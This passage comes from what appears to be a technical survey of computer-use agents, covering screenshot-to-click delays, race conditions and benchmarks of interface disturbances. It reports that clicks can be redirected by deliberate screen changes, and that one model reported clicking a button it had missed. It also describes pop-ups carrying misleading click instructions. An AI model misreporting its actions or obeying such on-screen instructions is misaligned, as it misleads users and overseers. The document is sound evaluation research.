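The rule can also end the wait too early, because a page can be still before it has finished loading. For example, it may show the word "Loading" without a spinner, or pause between two stages of loading.

### Playwright's checks before a click

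Playwright avoids the spinner problem by checking the target instead of the whole display. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting* guide, a click goes ahead only when all of these conditions hold:

- The description of the target matches exactly one element.
- The element is visible, meaning that it has a size above zero and the page's styling doesn't hide it.
- The element is stable, meaning that its bounding box, the rectangle around it, has stayed the same for at least two consecutive animation frames.
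- The element would receive the click, according to a hit test at the chosen point.
- The element is enabled.

Playwright waits until every check passes and returns an error if the time limit expires first. On a display that draws 60 frames per second, consecutive frames are about 17 milliseconds apart. The menu item in the earlier example moves 20 pixels in that time, so Playwright would keep waiting. Acquiescence, a library that makes the same comparison, records the element's position and size, waits for the next frame and checks that neither has changed. The testing tool WebdriverIO offers a similar wait as a separate command.

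Playwright also handles an element that the page replaces during the wait. In the guide's example, a website disables its Sign Up button while it checks whether a user name is available, then replaces it with an enabled one, which Playwright clicks.

Two matching frames show that the element isn't moving at that moment, but it may still move later. A Save button passes the check even if a late advertisement is about to push it down. So does a placeholder that occupies the same rectangle as the text that will replace it. Playwright's visibility check also counts a completely transparent element as visible.

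Before filling in a text field, Playwright checks that the field is visible, enabled and editable, but not that it is stable or uncovered. It makes no checks before sending a keypress. Developers can also set a `force` option to click without confirming that the target would receive the click.

Playwright checks that an element is ready before clicking it, but only if the agent acts through element commands. If the harness clicks the model's coordinates with Playwright's mouse function, it skips these checks. Even with element commands, the checks don't cover whether the page had finished loading when the agent took its screenshot, so an agent that misread a half-loaded table may still click the wrong button.

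### Watching between screenshots

Several research groups now record the screen between an agent's actions. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 149 desktop tasks in which something important can happen between two screenshots. In one task, a page briefly shows a cache error and an instruction to click Refresh, and an agent that misses the message keeps clicking Login. The best ordinary agent, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks.

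DynamicUI adds a screen recording. It groups similar frames into three clusters, and a model captions the central frame of each. Another model rates how relevant each frame is to the task. If the ratings are too low, the system doubles the number of clusters and repeats the process. A separate model reviews the agent's progress and suggests the next step. With these parts and a module that corrects the record of earlier actions, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 22.1% of the tasks.

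Choosing the frames seems to account for only a small part of this gain. Frame selection alone raised the score to 17.4%, one task more than the 16.8% achieved by supplying one evenly sampled frame. The choice of reviewing model made a larger difference. The score was 22.1% with GPT-5.4-mini as the reviewer, but 11.3% when Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed its own work, which was lower than without any of the additions. The system also requires at least three captions and three ratings before the agent chooses an action.

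Li and Shi (2026) propose a lighter design in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*. Their software samples the screen about three times a second and keeps a sample only if at least 1% of the pixels have changed since the last one it kept. It sends the model up to five of these images with the next screenshot. The model writes a short note about anything new, and the note stays in its history after the images are removed. The software also transcribes speech and lists the page's elements.

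They tested it on 100 browser tasks involving videos, live dashboards, spoken content and other changing material. Ten of the tasks involved brief messages.

| Model | Tasks solved, without and with the software | Brief-message tasks solved | Seconds per task | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38, 82 | 4, 9 | 40.6, 46.2 | $2.72, $1.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37, 57 | 2, 8 | 26.6, 50.6 | $3.23, $2.76 |
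| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21, 69 | 0, 9 | 55.3, 61.9 | $0.32, $0.16 |
| Fara-7B | 17, 34 | 4, 3 | 35.1, 90.7 | Run locally |

The cost fell because the agents needed fewer steps, but each task took longer because of the extra processing. The overall gains also overstate the value of watching the screen, because many tasks depended on sound and the reorganised prompt with its list of page elements alone raised Claude's score from 38 to 57. The extra images added 1 point by themselves and 10 once the model wrote notes about them. On the newer Gemini 3 Flash, they lowered the score by 12 points, apparently by making its actions less accurate.

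Sampling three times a second can miss anything that lasts less than about 300 milliseconds. The 1% threshold can also exclude small messages, such as a 200 × 40 pixel "Saved" label, which covers 0.4% of a 1920 × 1080 display.

NightWatch, a system by Su and colleagues, uses changes in the interface to decide when the agent should take a screenshot. It monitors ten frames a second with a small 0.8-billion-parameter model. After an action, it waits until the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds, then the small model checks whether the screen has settled and whether anything is still loading. If the screen is ready, the harness takes the next screenshot at once. The researchers trained the small model to distinguish a pause from the end of a transition by labelling moments in recorded sessions according to whether the screen changed during the following second. NightWatch can also interrupt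 the main model's reasoning when a new dialog, error or page appears, and restart the step with the current screen.

On the 100 desktop tasks, NightWatch reduced premature screenshots from 9.6% to 2.6% of steps. It cut time outside the main model's reasoning from 197 to 133 seconds per task, but tasks became only 8% faster overall because reasoning takes up most of the time. The success rate hardly changed (68.0%, compared with 66.3%). In a separate single run, the time outside reasoning was 180 seconds with a rule based only on still pixels and 113 seconds with NightWatch. The small model needs its own graphics processor.

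Su and colleagues also tried Li and Shi's software on 49 of its browser tasks, without sound or the list of page elements. It solved 37.4%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary screenshots and 44.2% for NightWatch. Scores varied by four or five points between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. Su and colleagues also developed a competing system and used a different model. Still, the results suggest that much of the original gain came from the sound and the element list. On the desktop tasks, Li and Shi's software raised the cost of model calls by 52%, whereas its developers had measured savings on their own tasks.

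NightWatch did not help with brief messages. It solved 33.3% of the ten tasks that involved them, compared with 36.7% for ordinary screenshots. Continuous capture can preserve a message's text, but it doesn't give the agent more time to respond. If an Undo button stays on screen for 4 seconds and the model needs 6.5 seconds to choose an action, the button will be gone before the click arrives, even if the harness captured it immediately.

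## Changes between the screenshot and the click

An interface can also change after the harness has captured a settled screen and the model has read it correctly. If the change affects the action, the agent is acting on a stale observation. Su and colleagues define a stale action as one that was valid on the screen in the screenshot but is no longer valid on the screen it reaches.

A developer can use the same comparison to find out why an agent clicked Cancel when it meant to click Save. The harness has to keep the screenshot the model used and capture another just before the click. If the model's point misses Save in the first image, the model made a grounding error. If the point is on Save in both images, the button didn't move, and the likely cause is the coordinate conversion or an invisible layer. If the point is on Save only in the first image, the screen changed between the two screenshots.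 In that case, the observation was stale if the dialog was at rest in the first image, or premature if the dialog was still sliding into place.

### A race known from file systems

Programmers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use race. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic case, which involves files on Unix-like systems. A program with high privileges checks that a user may read the file at a certain path, then opens the file at that path. Between the two steps, another program can make the path refer to a different file, such as one containing passwords, and the first program then opens that file without checking whether the user may read it.

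Operating systems offer two main defences. A program can open the file first and check it through the open handle, which stays attached to the same file even if the name changes. It can also use an atomic operation, which checks and acts in a single step, so nothing can happen in between.

A screen agent checks the screen when it takes a screenshot and acts when it clicks, and the screen can change in between. A coordinate such as (740, 435) refers to whatever is there when the click arrives, just as a file path refers to whatever file is there when a program opens it. An element reference is closer to a file handle, since it stays attached to the Save button if the dialog moves. However, it doesn't keep the rest of the page from changing, so a reference to a Buy button remains valid even when the price beside it changes.

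The second defence isn't available to browser agents. According to Jiang and colleagues, browsers have no standard command that checks a page and clicks on it in one step, and no way for an outside program to freeze a page while a model decides what to do. People don't need such a command, and freezing would interfere with pages that update themselves. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click with a condition attached and refuse the click if the condition no longer holds.

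### How long the gap lasts

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* reports that, on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness sent the mouse or keyboard event an average of 6.51 seconds after capturing the screen. The gap ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Ten tasks give only a rough estimate of the mean when times vary this much. If each task counts as one measurement, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 3.9 to 9.1 seconds. On a simple checkout page, the gap for the same model averaged 4.06 seconds and varied much less.

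Model calls take up most of this time. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed each stage of Agent S2, an open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks with GPT-4.1 as its main model. The table gives the lowest and highest per-application averages.

| Stage | Share of task time |
|---|---|
| Planning the next action | 48.9–59.2% |
| Reflecting on whether the last action worked | 15.9–45.2% |
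| Finding the coordinates | 3.1–6.1% |
| Looking up instructions, once per task | 0.7–8.9% |
| Taking screenshots | 1.0–3.6% |
| Carrying out actions | 0.9–2.3% |

Planning and reflection together took 75% to 94% of the time for the whole task, not of the gap between the screenshot and the click. Planning and finding coordinates happen in that gap, but reflection does only if the agent then plans from the same screenshot. Even so, speeding up the screen capture or the mouse command will hardly shorten the gap.

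The gap also tends to grow during a task. Agent S2 sends the model a history of all its earlier steps, and late steps took up to three times as long as early ones. The longer delay matters because the last steps often send an email or submit a payment. Adding the accessibility tree can lengthen the gap further, since generating it took between 3 and 26 seconds, depending on the application.

Newer models have not clearly shortened the gap between screenshot and click. By Su and colleagues' timings, model calls for MiMo-V2.6-Flash take about 469 seconds per desktop task, or about 16 seconds for each of roughly 29 steps. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) report that Qwen3.8-27B took 5.3 seconds to respond when it only had to click a notification. They brought the same model's median response time below 4 seconds with a controller that avoids separate calls for reflection and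 grounding.

*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the shortest time, a median of 0.57 seconds for the open model Holo-3.1-35B-A3B. The model had to press one of three keys as prompted, which takes far less reasoning than filling in an invoice. None of these studies timed the newest commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### How a small risk adds up

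Suppose that events which change the agent's target arrive at random, once every five minutes on average, and that they are independent of each other and of the agent's actions. The chance that at least one arrives during a gap of *g* seconds is then

1 − e^(−*g*/300)

With a gap of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click, each action has about a 2.1% chance of such an event. Over 50 actions, the agent is exposed for 50 × 6.51 = 325.5 seconds, and the chance of at least one event rises to about 66%.

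| Gap | Chance per action | Chance over 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 seconds (Holo-3.1, pressing a key) | 0.2% | 9% |
| 3.18 seconds (Claude Opus 4.6, shortest) | 1.1% | 41% |
| 6.51 seconds (Claude Opus 4.6, mean) | 2.1% | 66% |
| 13.23 seconds (Claude Opus 4.6, longest) | 4.3% | 89% |
| 16 seconds (MiMo-V2.6-Flash, model time only) | 5.2% | 93% |

The rate of one change every five minutes is an assumption, and real rates differ widely between interfaces. In Su and colleagues' desktop tests, something on the screen changed during the gap in 17.4% of steps, but the target itself changed in only 1.2% of aimed actions. With a 16-second gap, that is about one change to the target every 22 minutes, so the assumed rate is too high for these mostly still screens. It is too low for web pages that keep changing. On 49 web tasks with such pages, the target changed before 15.9% of aimed actions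 when the researchers turned off NightWatch's final check.

The assumption of independence also fails, partly because changes tend to cluster on particular pages. If one task in ten takes place on a live dashboard where the target changes every 30 seconds, and the other nine use pages that never change, the average rate is still one change every five minutes. But almost every 50-action task on the dashboard would meet at least one change and the others would meet none, so about 10% of tasks would be affected instead of 66%. An average rate can therefore overstate the risk for ordinary tasks and understate it for tasks on the dashboard.

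The agent causes many changes itself. If it fills in a postcode, the form may load a list of addresses two seconds later and push the next field down. Such changes come soon after an action, so doubling an already long gap between the screenshot and the click doesn't double the risk from them. Waiting for the screen to settle before taking the screenshot avoids many of them.

Other changes follow a timer. If a carousel turns every 5 seconds, a gap of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click always includes at least one turn. If changes came at random with the same average interval, only 73% of such gaps would include at least one.

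An agent can reduce its exposure by carrying out several actions from one screenshot. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand the steps a person would need for each OSWorld task. Tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc took an average of 13.6 actions, which could be combined into 5.9 groups, each needing only one look at the screen. At 6.51 seconds per look, grouping reduces the total exposure from about 89 seconds to 38. But later actions in a group can also run into changes caused by earlier ones, such as a suggestion list opening over the next field.

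### Changed layouts, new prices and expired codes

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change according to what becomes out of date. An element action protects against only one of them.

| What changes | Ordinary example | Result of a coordinate action | Result of an element action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A carousel turns from advertisement A to advertisement B | Opens B | Opens A, or usually fails if A has gone |
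| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 beside an unmoved Buy button, and the user's limit is $600 | Buys at $700 | Buys at $700 |
| Validity | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | Submits the expired code | Submits the expired code |

One study tested ten open-source agents on nine custom-built pages and five live websites. The three agents that acted on page elements avoided the error in all five cases where the layout changed, while the seven that clicked coordinates failed all five. One of the seven, Midscene, failed even though it reads the page's structure, because it still clicks coordinates. All ten agents failed every case involving changed data or expired codes.

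Jiang and colleagues timed each change on their own pages to happen while the agent was choosing its action. Their results therefore show what happens when a page changes between the screenshot and the click, not how often this happens. The live sites provide some evidence that such changes also occur in ordinary use. On the Forbes home page, for example, an advertisement loaded late and covered part of the area a reader would click.

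Changed data is probably the hardest of the three to notice afterwards. The agent presses the right button, the shop accepts the order, and no error appears. The agent's record contains a sound reason for the purchase, because the price was below the limit when the agent took the screenshot. The shop could prevent this by rejecting any order whose price differs from the one the page displayed, since its server can check the price and accept the order in one step.

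Expired codes are easier to notice, but they can trap the agent in a loop where it reads a code, submits it too late, receives an error, and tries again with the next code. Many authenticator apps replace their code every 30 seconds. If an agent reads the code at a random moment, the code will expire before it is submitted about 22% of the time with a 6.51-second delay, and about 53% of the time with a 16-second delay. Many servers accept an old code for a little longer, which lowers these figures.

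Tests in both *Atomicity for Agents* and *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* showed that somebody can also redirect an agent's clicks by deliberately changing the screen between the screenshot and the click. In one set of 45 trials, Claude Opus 4.6 located the intended button correctly, but every click went to something else. The model still reported that it had clicked the button.

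### Why better recognition does not remove the race

A more accurate model would not have avoided those 45 errors, because the screenshot contained no sign of the coming change. Chen and Wang tested this with small tasks, such as clicking a moving balloon, under three conditions. In the first, the interface paused while the model worked. In the second, the model saw the interface changing, but the harness still accepted an answer that had been correct at the start. In the third, the interface changed and the action had to be correct when it arrived.

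When the balloon moved at 8 pixels per second, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every trial under the first two conditions and in none under the third. Under the third, it answered within the time limit, but the balloon had moved away from the point it chose. The results were the same for a trading signal that reversed after two seconds. Since the model could solve both tasks when its answer stayed valid, poor recognition doesn't explain the failures.

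In a further test, Chen and Wang kept the model call and click time the same and varied only the screenshot used to position the click. At speeds of 4 to 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed and clicks based on the latest one always hit. The tasks were artificial, with simple movements, and the researchers wrote the method of updating the position for each task. The results are good evidence about the cause of the misses, but they don't show how often office software behaves this way.

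Updating the click position helps only if the screen changes before the agent commits to the action. Chen and Wang classify later changes separately, because a newer screenshot can no longer correct the click and the harness can only deliver the click sooner. Updating the position also can't correct the choice of action, so the agent needs to make a new decision when, for example, a trading signal reverses.

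Recognising the target more carefully can make a click more likely to miss, because it usually takes longer. When the balloon moved at only 2 pixels per second, the original click hit it in all 100 trials, but when the harness detected the movement and ran the model again on a newer screenshot, all 100 trials failed. Chen and Wang attribute this to the delay from the second model call, which added up to 6.1 seconds in their tests. Running the model again worked almost every time when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still.

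A faster model reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Dong and colleagues tested Holo-3.1, which had a median response time of 0.57 seconds, on prompts to press a key. It pressed the requested key in none of 42 trials when the prompt stayed on the screen for half a second, and in 21 of 42 when it stayed for 0.65 seconds. It never pressed a wrong key, so it failed because it was too late, not because it misread the prompt. Checking the target again just before the click can reduce the remaining gap to a fraction of a second, but the interface can still change in that time.

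## How interface disturbances affect whole tasks

A missed click doesn't always make an agent fail its task. If a chat window covers the Save button and the agent clicks the chat by mistake, the next screenshot shows an open conversation, and the agent can close it and press Save. An agent can also click every target accurately and still fail, for example by repeatedly pressing Retry on a page that will never load. Or it can finish the task unsafely, for example by dismissing a warning that the user needed to see.

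Single-click scores are therefore a poor guide to task completion. UI-TARS-1.5, one of the small models in the zoom experiment, found 91% of directly named targets on ordinary web pages but completes only about 24% of OSWorld's desktop tasks. Those tasks also require planning, so clicking errors explain only part of the gap. To measure how a disturbance affects a whole task, researchers have to let the agent continue after the disturbance occurs.

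### Seven agents on disturbed websites and phones

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds interface disturbances to 207 tasks, 172 on websites and 35 in Android apps. The web tasks use saved copies of sites such as Google, the BBC and Amazon, with added scripts that produce the disturbances. For the phone tasks, the researchers changed the source code of five open-source apps. They count 42 types of disturbance in four categories.

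| Category | Examples | Relative loss in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Very slow loading, an unexpected redirect, an incoming call | 35.3% |
| Logical | Misleading labels, text in a regional dialect | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | A CAPTCHA, menus that open only under the pointer, sideways scrolling | 23.1% |
| Visual | Cookie banners, tiny or low-contrast text, a blurred page | 16.0% |

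The relative loss is the drop in completion rate divided by the rate without disturbances, so a drop from 40% to 30% is a relative loss of 25%.

The researchers tested seven agent frameworks, which are published packages that combine a harness with instructions for a model. Six ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each framework attempted each task three times with the disturbance and three times without it, with at most ten steps per attempt. A task counted as completed if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

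Every framework completed fewer tasks under disturbance. On websites, the relative loss ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus to 42.9% for WebVoyager, whose completion rate fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Self-Operating Computer completed the most tasks in both conditions, 85.6% without disturbances and 71.4% with them. The two phone agents each completed 40.0% of tasks without disturbances. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E fell to 25.7% and AppAgent to 8.6%, a relative loss of 78.6% for AppAgent.

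The phone results come from few tasks. With disturbances, the number of tasks AppAgent completed fell from 14 to 3, and the number Mobile-Agent-E completed fell from 14 to 9. If the disturbances had no effect, about as many tasks would switch from failure to success as from success to failure. A net loss of 11 tasks would then have at most about a 1% chance of occurring, while a net loss of five would have at least a 6% chance. The evidence that disturbances harmed AppAgent is therefore good, but the evidence that they harmed Mobile-Agent-E is only suggestive.

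Results for individual types of disturbance are even weaker evidence, because 207 tasks across 42 types is only about five per type. Wu and colleagues report relative losses of 100% for incoming calls and notification banners on phones, but this may mean the agents failed only a handful of tasks they could otherwise complete.

The categories also don't match the causes of failure in earlier sections. The visual category combines style changes with elements that cover the page. Blurring the page barely reduced performance, while placing another web page in a frame inside the first reduced it by up to 100%, so the average of 16.0% is a poor measure of the effect of occlusion. The temporal category consists mostly of pages that load slowly, fail or redirect, along with interruptions such as calls, so its 35.3% figure doesn't measure failures caused by the screen changing between a screenshot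 and a click.

These losses also do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because every disturbed attempt contains a disturbance by design. If behavioural disturbances occurred in one task in ten, a 23.1% loss on those tasks would reduce overall completion by about 2.3%.

### Detours and the ten-step limit

In one task, an agent had to find a white dress on a shopping site. Without a disturbance, it typed the words into the search box, pressed the button and reported a dress. With the disturbance, it clicked a deceptive banner that took it to another page. It then opened the page's source code and searched it for "white dress", then "dress". It went back to the original page and entered the search correctly, but reached its step limit before it could report a result.

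The agent had recovered, and with a few more steps it might well have finished. Some delays therefore count as failures under the ten-step limit. People completed the tasks in a trial sample within ten steps even with the disturbances, so the limit isn't unreasonably tight, but a company that allows an agent 50 steps could see smaller drops in performance. The limit also affects frameworks unequally, because one step is a full cycle of observing and acting, and some frameworks perform several actions per cycle.

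Wu and colleagues measured such detours by comparing each disturbed attempt with an undisturbed one. They counted the steps they would have to change, remove or add to turn one sequence into the other, then divided by the number of steps in the undisturbed one to get a difference rate. For example, if the undisturbed attempt takes five steps and the disturbed one changes one step and adds two, the difference rate is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

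Each framework's average rate was between 0.79 and 1.34. Self-Operating Computer had the highest rate and completed the most disturbed tasks, while AppAgent had the lowest rate and completed the fewest. The researchers suggest that Self-Operating Computer kept trying other routes, while AppAgent may often have stopped early. A long detour can thus be a sign of recovery, although it takes time and gives the agent more chances to press something harmful.

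Even when both attempts succeeded, the average difference rate was 0.81. Some of this is ordinary variation, because two undisturbed attempts by the same agent would also differ. The study does not report how large that variation is, so the share that the disturbances caused is unknown.

### Completed tasks and unsafe actions

The safety score is the share of attempts in which the agent took none of the actions the researchers had listed as unsafe for the task. Disturbances lowered Claude Computer Use's score from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest decline among the web agents. Both phone agents scored 100% without disturbances, but Mobile-Agent-E fell to 80.0% and AppAgent to 54.3% with them.

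An attempt can count as both completed and unsafe. If an agent clicks a false advertisement, then returns to the shop and finds the right dress, the completion rate doesn't show the unsafe click, and a user who looks only at the final result may not notice it either.

The websites were local copies, and some disturbances led to a page that read "You are hijacked!" in place of a harmful result. The fall in Claude Computer Use's score therefore doesn't mean that it caused real harm in a fifth of its attempts. The score also counts all unsafe actions equally, so one click on a false advertisement lowers it as much as repeated attempts to send private data. Because Claude Computer Use was the only framework running on a Claude model, the comparison can't separate the model's effect from the framework's.

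Some of the disturbances, such as misleading labels, false search boxes and deceptive video thumbnails, are less ordinary than the study's term "non-adversarial" suggests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their logical disturbances overlap with deceptive design. Deceptive elements do exist on the web, but an agent that falls for a false search box has a different weakness from one that clicks before a page has loaded. The safety results probably depend heavily on these deceptive elements.

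GPT-5.5 judged completion and safety from the recorded attempts. In a trial, it agreed with human judges on completion in 94.4% of cases and on safety in 97.2%. Those percentages would fit a sample of 36 attempts, with two disagreements on completion and one on safety. If the sample was that small, the true disagreement rate on completion could be as high as 19%.

The judge's instructions were also lenient. The judge had to count a task as completed if the agent took the correct action at any point, even if the agent became confused afterwards. It also had to ignore any error after that action, because a saved copy of a shop can't process an order. A task could therefore count as completed even if the order would not have gone through. The same instructions applied with and without disturbances, so they probably distort the relative losses less than the completion rates.

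### Coordinates and elements under visual disturbances

Under visual disturbances, the number of completed tasks fell less for the three frameworks that choose coordinates than for the three that choose elements, even though element actions have several advantages over coordinate actions when a target moves.

| Framework | Platform | How it chooses a target | Relative loss under visual disturbances |
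|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Web | Through text-based tools | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Desktop | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Desktop | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Web | Elements | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Web | Elements | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Phone | Elements | 62.5% |

The result seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' test, in which only the agents that acted on elements still worked after the layout changed. But that test moved the target while the agent was choosing its action, whereas most of these disturbances restyle or cover the page. Wu and colleagues suggest that a disturbance can make the list of elements differ from the visible page. For example, an agent that relies on the list has little reason to close an advertisement that covers a button.

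The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory. If the ranking of these six frameworks were random, all three coordinate-based ones would rank above the other three one time in 20. The frameworks also differ in instructions, error recovery and, in Claude's case, the model. On phones, the percentages imply that Mobile-Agent-E went from eight completed tasks to seven and AppAgent from eight to three, a difference of four tasks.

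OpenManus received no screenshots in this test, only messages and the text output of its tools, so a blurred page or an ugly font would hardly affect it. Its small loss is therefore weak evidence that it has a better way of choosing targets. These results are a reason to test an element-based agent on covered pages, but they don't justify replacing element actions with coordinates.

### One success in three attempts

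If an agent succeeds in half its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The first figure is useful when a failed attempt does no harm and somebody can recognise the successful one, as when an agent looks up a train time. The second is more relevant to a company that wants an agent to pay one invoice every morning. The company needs consistent success because it can't safely attempt each payment three times and choose the best result.

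Counting a task as passed when at least one of three attempts succeeds can also hide much of the damage from a disturbance, such as a drop in the success rate of a single attempt from 80% to 50%.

| Measure | Without the disturbance | With the disturbance | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single attempt succeeds | 80% | 50% | 37.5% |
| At least one of three succeeds | 99.2% | 87.5% | 11.8% |
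| All three succeed | 51.2% | 12.5% | 75.6% |

The effect on the published results depends on how success varies between tasks. Self-Operating Computer's fall from 85.6% to 71.4% is a relative loss of 16.6%. If every task were equally difficult, these figures would imply that single attempts succeeded 47.6% of the time without disturbances and 34.1% with them, a relative loss of 28%. All three attempts would then succeed in only about 11% of undisturbed tasks and 4% of disturbed ones. If the agent instead always completes some tasks and never completes the rest, the relative loss is 16.6% whether we count single attempts, tasks with at least one success, or tasks in which all three attempts succeed. Real tasks probably fall between these cases. The researchers ran all three attempts but did not publish the success rate of single attempts or the share of tasks in which all three succeeded.

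An agent's rate of consistent success can be much lower than its average success rate. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, filled phone apps with content suited to different user profiles and gave agents the same tasks for each user. Six models completed between 47.5% and 53.7% of the tasks on average, but the share that a model completed for every user was only 16.7% to 25.8%. These results reflect differences in screen content as well as chance variation in the model's behavior, so they don't show how consistent repeated attempts on one screen would be. The test does resemble the situation of a company that gives all its staff the same agent.

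A model's average success rate can rise without its results becoming more consistent across users. When Park and colleagues trained one of the models on examples of successful tasks, its average rose from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of task types it completed for every user fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. That fall is small and would match a drop from 27 to 24 of 120 task types, but the extra successes evidently did little for tasks that failed for only some users. A further round of training, which rewarded success on the parts of the screen that differ between users, raised the two figures to 64.5% and 27.5%.

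### Pop-ups, smaller screenshots and extra windows on the desktop

Most interactive tests of this kind cover one platform. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, D-GARA disturbs Android apps and StressWeb disturbs websites. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine disturbances to the 369 desktop tasks of OSWorld, for 3,321 combinations. Despite its name, it was intended to test ordinary faults rather than attacks. OSWorld checks the final state with a program written for each task, for example by examining the edited file, so these scores don't depend on a model's judgement.

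The agents worked from screenshots alone. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed with no disturbance and under three of the nine disturbances.

| Model | No disturbance | Pop-ups | Resolution change | Extra application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 10.3% | 11.7% | 19.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.9% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.2% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
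| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.2% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.2% | 0.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 4.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

These models are all older than the ones Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now recommend for computer use, and several completed few of the tasks even without disturbances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, dropped from about 16 completed tasks to 5 when pop-ups appeared. The three UI-TARS models are better for comparison because they completed more tasks.

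Pop-ups hurt UI-TARS-1.5 the most. It completed the most tasks without disturbances, but fewer than either of its relatives with pop-ups. Unlike ordinary pop-ups, these exist only in the screenshot. The software draws a box over a quarter of the image, using a method from a study of attacks on agents, so a click on the box reaches whatever program is underneath. By default, the box contains a message about installing an extension and an instruction to click at stated coordinates. Because the test combines a covered screen with a misleading instruction, it probably measures whether a model obeys on-screen text more than how well it handles occlusion.

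The resolution change halves the screenshot to 960 × 540 and leaves the display at 1920 × 1080, so the harness has to double the model's coordinates before clicking. Sun and colleagues don't describe this conversion, and they report that UI-TARS-1.5's clicks missed their targets in this condition. The loss may therefore come partly from the harness and partly from the smaller image, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

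The extra application is closest to an ordinary desktop fault. At the start of a task, the software opens an unrelated program, usually the code editor VS Code, in a real window that the agent can move or close. UI-TARS-1.5 completed about a fifth fewer tasks under this disturbance. In WinDeskGround, the same model located fewer than a fifth of targets that were at least half covered. The loss is plausibly smaller here because the new window may not cover anything the agent needs, and the agent has several steps to bring the right window forward. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse, dropping from about 30 completed tasks to 10.

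Among the other disturbances, scattering fifty red stars over the screenshot lowered UI-TARS-1.5's score by less than one percentage point. Minimising all windows at the third step lowered it by 3.4 points, and locking the screen before the task began lowered it by 13.7. The paper gives the step limit as 10 in one place and 15 in another, so it is hard to judge how many steps the agents had to recover.

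### An onlooker that describes what changed

Recorded attempts show UI-TARS-1.5 misunderstanding changes that it didn't cause. In one, the harness imitated an accidental touch by clicking a random button while the agent was creating a file, and a menu opened. The agent turned to the menu and tried to save a file that didn't exist yet. In another, the harness minimised the window, and the agent concluded that its own last click had closed it. When the network was down, the agent kept trying to load pages.

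Sun and colleagues added a second agent, called the onlooker, to catch such mistakes. Before the task begins, it checks the first screenshot for a locked screen or a lost connection and asks for repairs if it finds either. After each action, it compares the screenshots from before and after and briefly describes what changed. The main agent receives these descriptions with its history. The researchers also trained the main agent by reinforcement learning on screens with visual disturbances.

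The combined system completed 27.8% of undisturbed tasks, 3.6 points more than UI-TARS-1.5 alone. Averaged over the nine disturbances, it completed 22.3%, 4.2 points more than UI-TARS-1.5's 18.1%. The combined system is therefore better with or without disturbances, and its advantage is only slightly larger with them.

Completion rose from 10.3% to 21.5% with pop-ups and from 10.5% to 20.2% with a locked screen, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% with the smaller screenshots. With an extra application, it rose by 1.9 points, less than it did without any disturbance. The small improvement with smaller screenshots would fit a conversion error, which better recognition can't correct.

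When the onlooker reports a locked screen, someone or something else has to unlock it, so the gain comes from repair rather than from a more resilient agent. If the onlooker detected every locked screen and every repair worked, the score should return to about 27.8%. It reached only 20.2%, which suggests that the onlooker missed some locked screens or that some repairs failed.

It's hard to tell how much the onlooker contributed by itself because the main results combine its effect with that of the training. The researchers do report that success fell when they removed any part of the system and rose when they used a stronger model as the onlooker. They also took 128 training tasks from the same test and don't say whether they excluded those tasks from the final scores. If they didn't exclude them, the improvement would be smaller on new tasks.

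For some faults, the agent shouldn't try to continue. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes 200 tasks with anomalies such as login pages, CAPTCHAs, slow pages and lost connections, and the possible answers include waiting and asking for a person. An agent can therefore be right to stop at a CAPTCHA, whereas the judge in RealGUINoise gives no credit to an agent that gives up. GUI-Robust uses recorded screenshots, so a wrong click doesn't change the next image, and the test can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake and recover.

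## Re-reading the target before acting

After the model chooses a click, the harness can check the screen again before sending it. This catches many changes that happen while the model is working, but it also interrupts some clicks that would have landed correctly.
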